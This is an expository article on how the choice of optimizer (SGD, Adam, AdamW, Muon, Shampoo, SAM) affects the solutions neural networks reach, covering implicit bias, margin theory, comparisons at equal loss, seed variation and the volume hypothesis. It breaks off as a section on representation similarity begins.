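# Whether the Choice of Optimizer Changes What a Neural Network Learns and How It Behaves

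## Optimizers, hyperparameters and the many networks that fit the same data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples, and the optimizer is the rule that changes the weights at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, AdamW and Muon are optimizers. People mostly compare them by how many steps or how much computing they need to reach a given level of performance. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this comparison is incomplete because two optimizers can lead the same network, trained on the same data, to solutions that behave differently.

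The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the examples. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word fragment that came next. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Large models usually go through at least two rounds of training. Pretraining is the long first run, on broad data such as web text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues on narrower data, such as questions paired with good answers. In both rounds, people choose an optimizer and its hyperparameters, which are the settings that training does not adjust, such as learning rate, batch size, weight decay and training length.

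A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the same examples about equally well. A training procedure tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, and researchers call this tendency implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss.

### A model with two weights

A simple example is a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that outputs *a*x₁ + *b*x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example is the input (2, 1) with the target 5. The model fits this example perfectly whenever 2*a* + *b* = 5, and the solutions to that equation form a line.

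If both weights start at zero and the loss is ½(2*a* + *b* − 5)², the gradient is (2*a* + *b* − 5) times (2, 1). Every step of gradient descent changes *a* twice as much as *b*, so the weights reach the line 2*a* + *b* = 5 at (2, 1). Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so both weights rise equally. With steps small enough not to jump over the line, they reach it at (5/3, 5/3).

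Both solutions have zero loss. On the input (0, 1), which was not in the training data, the model from gradient descent predicts 1 and the model from sign descent predicts 5/3, and the data do not determine which is right.

Of all the points on the line, (2, 1), where gradient descent ends, is the closest to zero in ordinary distance, and (5/3, 5/3), where sign descent ends, is the one whose largest weight is smallest. In general, when a least-squares problem has more unknowns than equations, gradient descent started from zero converges to the solution of minimum Euclidean norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) starts from this known result. The starting point also matters, since gradient descent from (1, 0) ends at (2.2, 0.6). The sign-descent answer is this simple because there is only one example, so the signs of the gradient stay the same all the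 way. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) warns that for some methods, including the family that sign descent belongs to, the bias can be independent of step size in regression but not in classification, or the other way round.

### The update rules

Write *W* for the weights, *G* for their gradient and η for the learning rate. Plain SGD subtracts ηG at each step; "stochastic" means that the gradient comes from a random batch of examples and not from the whole dataset. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average, which smooths out the noise:

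$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta M_t.$$

Adam keeps a second running average, this time of the squared gradient, and divides by its square root, entry by entry:

$$V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t^2, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for the averages having started at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays steady, the ratio is close to plus or minus one, whatever the gradient's size. Without the two averages and ε, Adam is exactly sign descent. In the two-weight model, Adam without ε also moves along the diagonal to (5/3, 5/3), even with both averages on, because one entry of the gradient is always twice the other and the division cancels that factor of two.

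AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write it as

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon},$$

where λ sets the strength. The shrinking happens outside the fraction. If the decay entered through the gradient, Adam's division would rescale it too, and weights with large gradients would shrink less than the others.

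These rules treat the weights as one long list of numbers. Shampoo and Muon use the fact that most weights sit in matrices, one or more per layer. Understanding these two optimizers requires singular values. Every matrix is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), followed by a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, written $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The stretch factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the matrix's singular values, and together they are called its spectrum.

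Shampoo keeps two running sums for each matrix, $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, and multiplies the gradient on either side by inverse fourth roots, giving the update $L^{-1/4}GR^{-1/4}$. In outline, it turns down the directions that have already had large gradients. Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024), goes further. It takes the momentum matrix $M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$, discards the stretch factors and keeps the rotations:

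$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

Every nonzero singular value of the update is then one. Computing this exactly at every step would take too much computation, so implementations approximate it by applying a polynomial to the matrix a few times, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. The documentation page *Muon*, from the widely used software library PyTorch, gives five iterations as the default, restricts Muon to the matrices of hidden layers, and recommends a standard method such as AdamW for biases and embeddings. A network described as trained with Muon has therefore usually been trained with a second optimizer as well.

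Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the place at which training measures the gradient. As Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, it first moves the weights uphill by a small distance ρ, then computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|}\right).$$

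SAM aims to reach regions where the loss stays low under small changes of the weights. Its last step can also use AdamW or Muon, so SAM is a wrapper around another optimizer. In the two-weight model, SAM ends up within about ρ of where the optimizer would end up without it, because the loss curves equally at every point of the solution line and there is no flatter region to find.

### How evenly an update spreads over directions

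Two quantities summarize a spectrum in one number. The effective rank is the exponential of an entropy,

$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

and the stable rank is

$$\mathrm{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank and the effective rank both equal one when a single direction carries everything, and *n* when *n* directions carry equal shares. The stable rank depends heavily on the top singular value and is never larger than the effective rank. Published effective ranks are not always comparable, because papers define the measure in two ways. Ruan and colleagues square the singular values, as above. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) does not, which gives a higher effective rank for the same matrix when its nonzero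 singular values are unequal.

Suppose now that the gradient of a small layer is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. With averaging switched off, the optimizers turn this gradient into quite different updates.

| Rule | Rows of the update | Singular values | Effective rank | Stable rank |
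|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Sign descent (Adam simplified) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon, exact | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

SGD's update keeps the gradient's imbalance between the two directions. Sign descent removes the weaker direction completely. Muon and Shampoo without its running sums both produce the identity matrix, which is equally strong in both directions.

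Sign updates do not always have low rank. For the gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, −1), taking signs produces a matrix with two equal singular values. Muon's approximation is also inexact. PyTorch's default polynomial maps a singular value *s* to 3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. If the earlier example's matrix is first scaled to unit size, five rounds of this polynomial leave singular values of about 0.7 and 1.1, which is still more even than the original ratio of two to one. Stupariu and Manolache report an observation by Jordan and colleagues that, in real networks, the updates of Adam and of SGD with momentum are often close to low rank. This observation was part of the motivation for Muon.

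A network's weights are the sum of a random start and thousands of updates, so their spectrum can differ from that of any single update. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) says it is unclear how Muon's even updates affect the weights' spectrum, so only measurements on trained networks can show the effect.

### What the hyperparameters control

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Its value means little across optimizers because their updates differ in size. PyTorch's example code, for instance, gives Muon a learning rate of 0.02 and AdamW 0.0003 within the same network. The library also offers a rescaling that lets Muon reuse a learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

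Batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the optimizer averages before each step. Smaller batches give noisier gradients. According to Pascanu and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly observed that networks trained on noisy batches do better on new data than networks trained on the full dataset at every step. The traditional explanation is that noise stops training from settling into narrow minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Pascanu and colleagues also say that researchers disagree about whether "narrow" and "flat" are defined well enough to support this explanation.

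Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so its effect depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as much as on λ. With PyTorch's defaults for Muon (η = 0.001, λ = 0.1), the weights shrink by 0.01% per step. After 10,000 steps, a weight that received no gradient would have fallen to about 37% of its starting value. Decay also changes where training converges. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with λ = 0.1 converges to about (1.96, 0.98), a little short of a perfect fit.

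Training length is the number of steps, or equivalently the amount of data the network processes. For classifiers, it still matters even after the network fits its training examples.

### Optimizers as steepest descent under different norms

The two worked examples have a common explanation. "The direction that lowers the loss fastest" has no meaning until one has fixed how to measure the length of a step, and different optimizers correspond to different measures. A norm is a mathematical measure of length. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Bernstein and Newhouse define steepest descent as choosing the change Δ*w* that minimizes

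$$g^\top \Delta w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta w\|^2,$$

where *g* is the gradient and λ, here, is a penalty on large steps and not weight decay. The norm fixes the direction of the answer. The penalty only affects how far to go.

In the two-weight model, the negative gradient points along (2, 1). If the Euclidean length of the step is limited to one, the best step is (2, 1) divided by √5, which is gradient descent. If instead each weight can move by at most one (a limit on the infinity norm), both weights should move the full amount, so the best step is (1, 1), which is sign descent. For a weight matrix, if the limit is on the step's largest singular value (its spectral norm), the best step is −*UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the gradient. With their running averages turned off, Adam is steepest descent under the infinity norm and Shampoo is steepest descent under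 the spectral norm. Muon computes the spectral-norm step from the momentum matrix instead of the gradient.

The spectral norm seems to suit a layer of a network because it limits how much a step can change what the layer does. Zhong and colleagues point out that an orthogonalized step of size η can change the length of the layer's output by at most η times the length of its input. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that, for a linear model with squared error, the loss after a step is at most a quadratic function of the step's spectral norm, and that minimizing this bound gives exactly the spectral rule. In their account of Adam, sign descent also respects the division of the weights into layers. The infinity norm appears to ignore this division, but it equals the largest value of a certain matrix norm taken over the layers.

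This picture is idealized. Bernstein and Newhouse acknowledge that the precise role of the running averages may still be an open problem. Adam fits it least well because its update is a ratio of two averages that decay at different rates.

### What theory proves about margins

Training with squared error can stop at a perfect fit, but classification losses have no such stopping point. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. The direction of the weights can still converge. If the two-weight model is trained on the input (2, 1) with a positive label, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the usual one for two classes) grows the weights along (2, 1) indefinitely, while sign descent grows them along (1, 1).

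The theory describes this direction through the margin. For examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \min_i\; y_i\, f\!\left(x_i;\, \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right),$$

the output on the least secure training example after dividing the weights by their norm. A different norm gives a different margin, and different weights may maximize it. The theorems concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, qualify if they have no biases and no skip connections.

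Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, study steepest descent under any norm, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They prove that a smoothed version of the corresponding margin starts to rise as soon as the network fits its training data and never falls afterwards. They also prove that any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. These are first-order conditions, analogous to a zero slope, and do not guarantee the best margin or even a locally best one. Because the margin may still be changing, training length matters even for a classifier that reached 100% training accuracy long ago.

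*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to the optimizers that people use. Gradient descent with momentum tends towards KKT points for the Euclidean margin. For Adam without ε, the relevant norm is the largest absolute weight, and for Muon it is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. The usual hybrid applies Muon to the matrices and Adam to the other parameters. Its norm combines the two and depends on the ratio of their learning rates, so that ratio helps determine which margin grows.

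The assumptions are substantial. The network must be smooth in its weights, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks unless a further condition holds, and that condition appeared to fail in Gronich and Vardi's own experiments. The learning rate must decay on a suitable schedule, and they assume without proof that the direction of the weights converges. The result also depends on treating ε as negligible. Wang and colleagues had earlier kept ε in the formula and proved that Adam tends towards the Euclidean margin, like gradient descent, because ε eventually dominates the denominator as the gradients shrink towards zero. Gronich and Vardi argue that ε is negligible throughout a realistic run. That seems right for most practice, but it is uncomfortable that a constant meant only to avoid division by zero can change the theorem. For AdamW, Xie and Li showed instead that the limit points satisfy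 the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss subject to no weight exceeding a fixed size.

Gronich and Vardi also tested the theory by training networks with one hidden layer to sort 2,048 handwritten digits into even and odd, using ten random seeds and continuing until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with normalized steps produced the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon produced the largest spectral margin. Adam and a momentum version of sign descent produced the largest infinity-norm margins. Sign descent's was larger than Adam's, as expected if Adam only approximates sign descent. The ranking was the same with ReLU, which the proof does not cover. This is decent evidence that the theory describes small networks trained almost to the limit. The theorems do not apply to language models, because these have biases or skip connections and their pretraining stops with the loss far above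 zero.

### Why a single minimum hides all this

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. When a convex loss has a single minimum, all optimizers that converge to a minimum reach the same weights and differ only in speed. For example, adding a second example to the two-weight model, with input (0, 1) and target 1, makes (2, 1) the only solution. Gradient descent and sign descent then produce models that give the same output for every input.

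The choice of optimizer can matter even when the loss is convex, since the original two-weight loss is convex and has a line of minima. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) constructed a two-class problem, separable by a linear rule, on which gradient descent and SGD make no errors on new data, while Adam and two related methods have error rates arbitrarily close to one half, the rate of random guessing. They designed the problem to make that point, and AdamW, an adaptive method, became the standard choice for language models despite their advice to reconsider such methods. The construction still shows that a good fit to the training data does not determine what a model does on other data.

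Neural network losses are not convex and usually have many minima. Pascanu and colleagues describe recent work in which training jumps between basins of the loss during a short early phase, then settles into one during a much longer phase. Different optimizers take different paths, so the choice of optimizer can affect which basin that is. The field paid little attention to this, they explain, because theoretical and empirical studies suggested that nearly all local minima in large networks are about as good as the best one. People therefore treated training as if it were convex. But those studies compared performance, and two solutions can perform equally well on average and still differ on particular inputs, as (2, 1) and (5/3, 5/3) do.

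Networks with different weights do not necessarily behave differently. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. When two networks do behave differently, the difference is evidence of the optimizer's bias only if it is not simply the result of one network reaching a lower loss.

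## What it means to compare models at equal loss

Researchers who compare optimizers have to decide what to hold equal. They can match the training loss, match the loss on held-out data (data not used in training), or give each optimizer the same budget of data and steps. They can also train many models with each optimizer and compare the frontiers, which are the best trade-offs each optimizer reaches. A difference between two optimizers can appear in one of these comparisons and disappear in another.

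### Equal training loss and equal held-out loss

Comparing networks at equal training loss is closest to the two-weight model, where every point on the solution line has zero loss. With real networks this can mislead, because one network may have memorized its examples while another has found a rule that also works on new data. Their held-out losses will then differ, and any difference in robustness may just be another effect of overfitting.

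Classifiers are harder to compare at equal loss because their loss also depends on the scale of their outputs. If a two-class network scores the right label 2 higher than the wrong one, its logistic loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.127. Doubling all its outputs lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing any decisions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues faced this problem in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, which compares SGD with a method that guesses weights at random. In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they normalized the weights of each layer before computing the loss, and then compared only models whose losses fell in the same narrow range. Matching the models only on 100% training accuracy would have made SGD look much better, because most of the random guesses that fit the examples had a higher loss than the SGD models.

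Matching the held-out loss rules out ordinary overfitting as an explanation, but the loss is still an average. Suppose two models predict the same two words in a text. One gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the other gives the first word 1 and the second 0.25. Both have an average loss of 0.693. If the second word is a rare name, the models differ in how well they predict rare names, even though their average losses are equal.

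How the losses were matched also matters. The easiest way is to stop the faster run early, but that model then hasn't finished its training schedule. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so it has also spent less time training at low learning rates. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from the schedule or the training length rather than the optimizer.

### Equal budget and frontiers

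Suppose two language models train on the same text for the same number of steps, and the one trained with Muon ends at a held-out loss of 2.97 while the one trained with AdamW ends at 3.01. This gap means that the Muon model gives the correct next word fragment about 4% more probability, as a geometric average over predictions. If the Muon model also answers more questions correctly, the reason may be its lower loss. AdamW might well reach 2.97 too with a longer run, and that might produce the same improvement. To test whether the lower loss explains the higher question score, one can plot the score against the loss at many points along the AdamW run and see whether the Muon model lies off that curve.

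Equal steps are also not quite equal computation, because Muon's polynomial adds work to each step. A matched budget is still the natural comparison for someone who has to pick an optimizer and doesn't care why one model is better, but it is a poor way to find out whether the optimizer has its own bias.

A frontier is built from many checkpoints, saved from runs at many learning rates. In fine-tuning, for example, each checkpoint is plotted by its loss on the new task and its loss on the old data, and the frontier joins the points that no other point beats on both. If one optimizer's frontier lies entirely below another's, a single poorly chosen learning rate can't explain the difference.

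But a frontier includes only the best runs, so running more trials with an optimizer tends to improve its frontier. If two optimizers were identical and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 independent runs would beat the best of 5 by about 0.7 points on average. Two runs with the same loss may also have used very different learning rates, in which case comparing them mixes the effect of the optimizer with that of the learning rate. The frontiers may also cross, so that one optimizer is better at some losses and the other is better at others.

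### Unequal tuning

All four comparisons can be misleading if one optimizer was tuned more carefully than the other. Using the same learning rate for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because a rate that suits Muon can be far too large for AdamW. The usual remedy is to tune each optimizer separately, with the same number of trials over a comparably wide range.

Tuning can also remove an apparent effect. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) found that changing Adam's batch size changed how often training arrived at particular solutions, but that they could compensate by changing the learning rate. An experiment that varied only the batch size would have attributed the effect to batch size alone, when it depends on both settings.

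### Random seeds and underspecification

Two runs of the same optimizer with the same settings produce different networks if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much such networks differ. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

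One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A rate of 0.2 can come from β = 0.3 and D = 10 or from β = 0.7 and D = 2. Models that fitted the early cases identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which forecast gradient descent reached.

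In the neural network experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection, varying the seed and the initialization method for the new weights. They then tested all the models on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

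| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict which copies would do well on corrupted ones. Two copies with almost the same accuracy on ordinary images disagreed on 16% of those images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet.

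D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They pretrained BERT, a model with 340 million parameters, from five different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Those scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the models' scores on HANS, a test designed so that looking for shared words gives wrong answers. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between the models' gender-occupation associations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while their scores on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The pretraining seed also affected the results, so fine-tuning a single checkpoint many times underestimates the variation.

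The seed results set a minimum standard for claims about optimizers. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points when only the seed differs. A three-point gap between one SGD model and one AdamW model would therefore be weak evidence that the optimizer matters. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.1 points, and the same gap would be much stronger evidence. Few people can afford to pretrain a large language model ten times, so this kind of research is hard to do at that scale.

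D'Amour and colleagues matched models on accuracy rather than loss, and they did not compare optimizers. Their results show that equally accurate models can behave differently, but not whether different optimizers reliably produce different kinds of models.

### Language models with the same pretraining loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made the first clear case that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on other tasks. The researchers wanted models with the lowest possible pretraining loss, because all such models have the same loss. Nobody knows what that minimum is for ordinary text, so they generated artificial text from three known sources: a random grammar (minimum loss 3.196), a simple chain of hidden states (3.758), and a small existing language model called OPT (1.865). They trained networks to fill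 in hidden words, then tested them on other tasks, such as recovering which grammatical category had produced a stretch of text. In most of these tests they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its representations.

In one of three comparisons between models at nearly the same loss, training continued after the loss had levelled off, and accuracy on the other tasks kept rising. In another, larger models were more accurate by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the OPT text, although the loss had already stopped improving.

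The remaining comparison used a network of 235 million parameters, with an adversarial version deliberately trained to do badly on the later task. This version kept the pretraining objective but added a term that rewarded representations from which a classifier could not learn that task.

| Model, grammar text | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
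| Adversarial | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

On task B, the spoiled network did worse than an ordinary network with 9 million parameters. The lookup table is an imaginary network whose representation of a text is the list of correct probabilities for each word. It has a perfect loss but the worst scores in the table. The match was not exact, since the adversarial network's loss was 0.002 higher, but small differences in loss don't explain the scores. If they did, the lookup table should have scored best.

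Liu and colleagues explain the results by flatness. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace adds up the curvature in every direction, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model's loss never reaches zero, because more than one word can fit a gap. Individual batches therefore keep pushing the weights around even at a minimum. They prove that the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities are exactly right, so the pushes are strongest in the most sharply curved directions. The jitter makes the weights drift along the set of minima towards flatter places. In the limit of small learning rates, the drift follows

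$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big],$$

where Γ is the set of minima, ∇_Γ is the gradient along that set, *B* is the batch size, and one unit of *t* takes 1/η² steps. If the learning rate is halved, the same drift takes four times as many steps. This would explain why models keep improving long after their loss has stopped falling.

The measurements are consistent with this account. On a third grammar task, the standard network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial network. As model size grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. These are correlations, however, and the theorem covers plain SGD that starts from a minimum, whereas most of the networks were trained with AdamW. Liu and colleagues ran SGD separately to check the prediction about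 longer training, and the trace again fell while accuracy rose, by 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden-state text.

They also prove the link between flatness and usefulness in one toy case, a language of matching brackets. A network can fill in a missing bracket by counting the brackets of each kind, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. The counting solution activates only one of its two neurons for any input, while the random-feature solution activates many neurons that partly cancel each other out, which makes the loss more sharply curved. The flattest solution is the one that counts, and counting also works on bracket strings that break the rules of the language.

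This shows that language models with the same loss can have representations of different quality, but it doesn't show that ordinary optimizers cause such differences. The adversarial network proves that bad solutions exist, but nobody would train a model that way by accident, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare AdamW with SGD or any other ordinary optimizer at matched loss. They also say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real, large-scale text is not computationally feasible at present. Models trained on real text could therefore still reach a lower loss, and lowering it may matter more than choosing among models with the same loss.

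### The case for designing optimizers around their solutions

Pascanu and colleagues later made a broader claim that covers sparsity, the structure of representations and forgetting as well as accuracy. Their argument has four premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

The least controversial premise is that a network has many minima. The seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues support it directly, since 50 runs produced 50 different classifiers with nearly equal accuracy.

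The next premise is that optimizers take different paths to these minima. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set that training can reach. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, can in theory carry out any computation. But its gradients may shrink to almost nothing over long sequences, and then gradient-based training cannot find some of the solutions that exist. They make a similar point about the idea that large networks generalize well because training finds a solution close to the starting point. That explanation depends on small local steps, so a method that made large jumps would lose the benefit.

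The argument depends mostly on the premise that the endpoints differ in quality, and the new evidence for this is thin. Pascanu and colleagues compared Shampoo with other optimizers on small digit-recognition tasks. They tuned each optimizer separately and used the same starting weights in one of the two cases, but did not match the loss. They present these experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

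Pascanu and colleagues' last premise is that people can design how the solutions found by different optimizers differ. Their example is Power-propagation, which writes each weight θ as φ|φ|^(α−1), with α greater than 1, and trains φ. Small weights then receive small updates and tend to stay near zero, so people can delete many of them after training with little effect on performance. Pascanu and colleagues note that an optimizer can do the same thing without changing the network if it multiplies each weight's gradient by |θ|^β. A small gradient step on φ changes θ in proportion to |θ|^(2(α−1)/α), so α = 2 corresponds to β = 1. A weight of 0.01 then moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. The network becomes sparser, but training becomes slower and harder to tune. Adam, used carelessly, undoes much of this effect because it divides by the gradient's typical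 size.

Pascanu and colleagues raise an objection that follows from this example. If a change to the network can achieve whatever a change of optimizer achieves, researchers could fix the optimizer and work only on the network. They don't dispute the equivalence, but reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimizer, and that people who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually can't change its architecture but can change how they train it.

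They also consider the objection that people shouldn't build in biases by hand, and that a system should learn what it needs from data. They reply that every training method already has biases, chosen or not, so it is better to understand and use them. That seems correct, but it doesn't establish that the optimizer's bias is large enough to matter compared with the effects of data and scale.

### The case that loss is nearly sufficient

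Liu and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining loss usually correlates strongly with later performance, so one could reasonably argue that knowing the optimizer adds little once the loss is known. They cite studies by Kaplan, Hernandez and others that found this correlation as models grew, and they discuss several theoretical papers that derive good performance on later tasks from a good pretraining loss. These findings are compatible with Liu and colleagues' own results. Loss varies so much across models of very different sizes that it can predict scores well even if two models at the same loss differ by a few points. One can therefore rely on loss to choose between a small model and a large one, but a comparison of two optimizers on the same model is often about those few points.

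A more radical version of the view, the volume hypothesis, holds that solutions that work on new data take up much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't. Almost any search would therefore land on a good one, so gradient descent isn't what makes networks generalize. Chiang and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights for a small image classifier, with over 10,000 parameters, until a draw classified every training image correctly. At the same normalized loss, these random networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. Bad solutions were also available, since the architecture could fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. But random guessing is so slow that the training sets had only 2 to 32 images. For larger sets, they used gradient-free searches that improve a solution step by step, and they concede that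 those results don't directly support the hypothesis.

An earlier experiment in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* suggests the same conclusion. It used 13 methods, 11 of them gradient-based, to train one image classifier. With every method, the classifier generalized far better than a linear model, although the results were not identical.

Mingard and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used SGD to train a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 examples, stopped each run once it made no training errors, and recorded how the network labelled 100 test images. They did this a million times and compared the results with random sampling of weights that fit the same data. They estimated the random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible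 labellings, a few dozen accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 labellings that both methods found made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the random samples. Adam and other variants of SGD gave similar agreement, with small but measurable differences between optimizers.

These results explain a lot about why networks generalize, but they don't rule out Pascanu and colleagues' claim. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same if they agreed on 100 ordinary test images, but such networks could still disagree on corrupted images or have different representations. Most runs also stopped at the first error-free pass, before the long phase in which, according to the margin theorems, different optimizers move the weights in different directions. Finally, 2.3% of SGD's results did not appear in the random samples, which might matter if the property of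 interest is rare.

It is also not settled when the volume hypothesis holds. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes Chiang and colleagues' result to the architecture, because most random settings of an ordinary network compute simple functions. The result held with a different loss function but not with an architecture that lacks this bias toward simple functions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, random guessing generalizes worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that earlier experiments gave conflicting results because they used training sets of different sizes. In their simplified binary networks, the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank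 as the training set grew.

The strongest practical reason to doubt that optimizers matter much is that other changes can have very large effects. D'Amour and colleagues found that moving from ResNet-50 to BiT, which has a larger network and a much larger dataset, raised accuracy on pixelated images by 36 points, about 15 times the standard deviation between seeds. BiT was also more accurate on ordinary images, so the comparison is not at equal performance, and the choice of optimizer might still matter between two models as good as BiT. BiT models trained with different seeds were also not interchangeable. On images with changed contrast, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

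## Measuring whether two networks learned the same representation

Two networks can be the same in at least three senses. They can have the same outputs, measured by comparing their predictions or losses on the same inputs. They can have the same geometry, meaning that inputs whose activations are close together in one network are also close together in the other. And they can have the same individual features, meaning that a neuron or direction that responds to dog faces in one network has a counterpart in the other.

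Two networks can have the same representation in one sense and different representations in another. Rotating a layer's activations can change every neuron's activation, but it preserves the distances between the activations for different inputs. The network's outputs also stay the same if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. The claim that Adam and SGD learn different representations therefore means little unless we know which sense is meant.

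### Centred kernel alignment

The most common measure of geometry is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares networks without pairing up their neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

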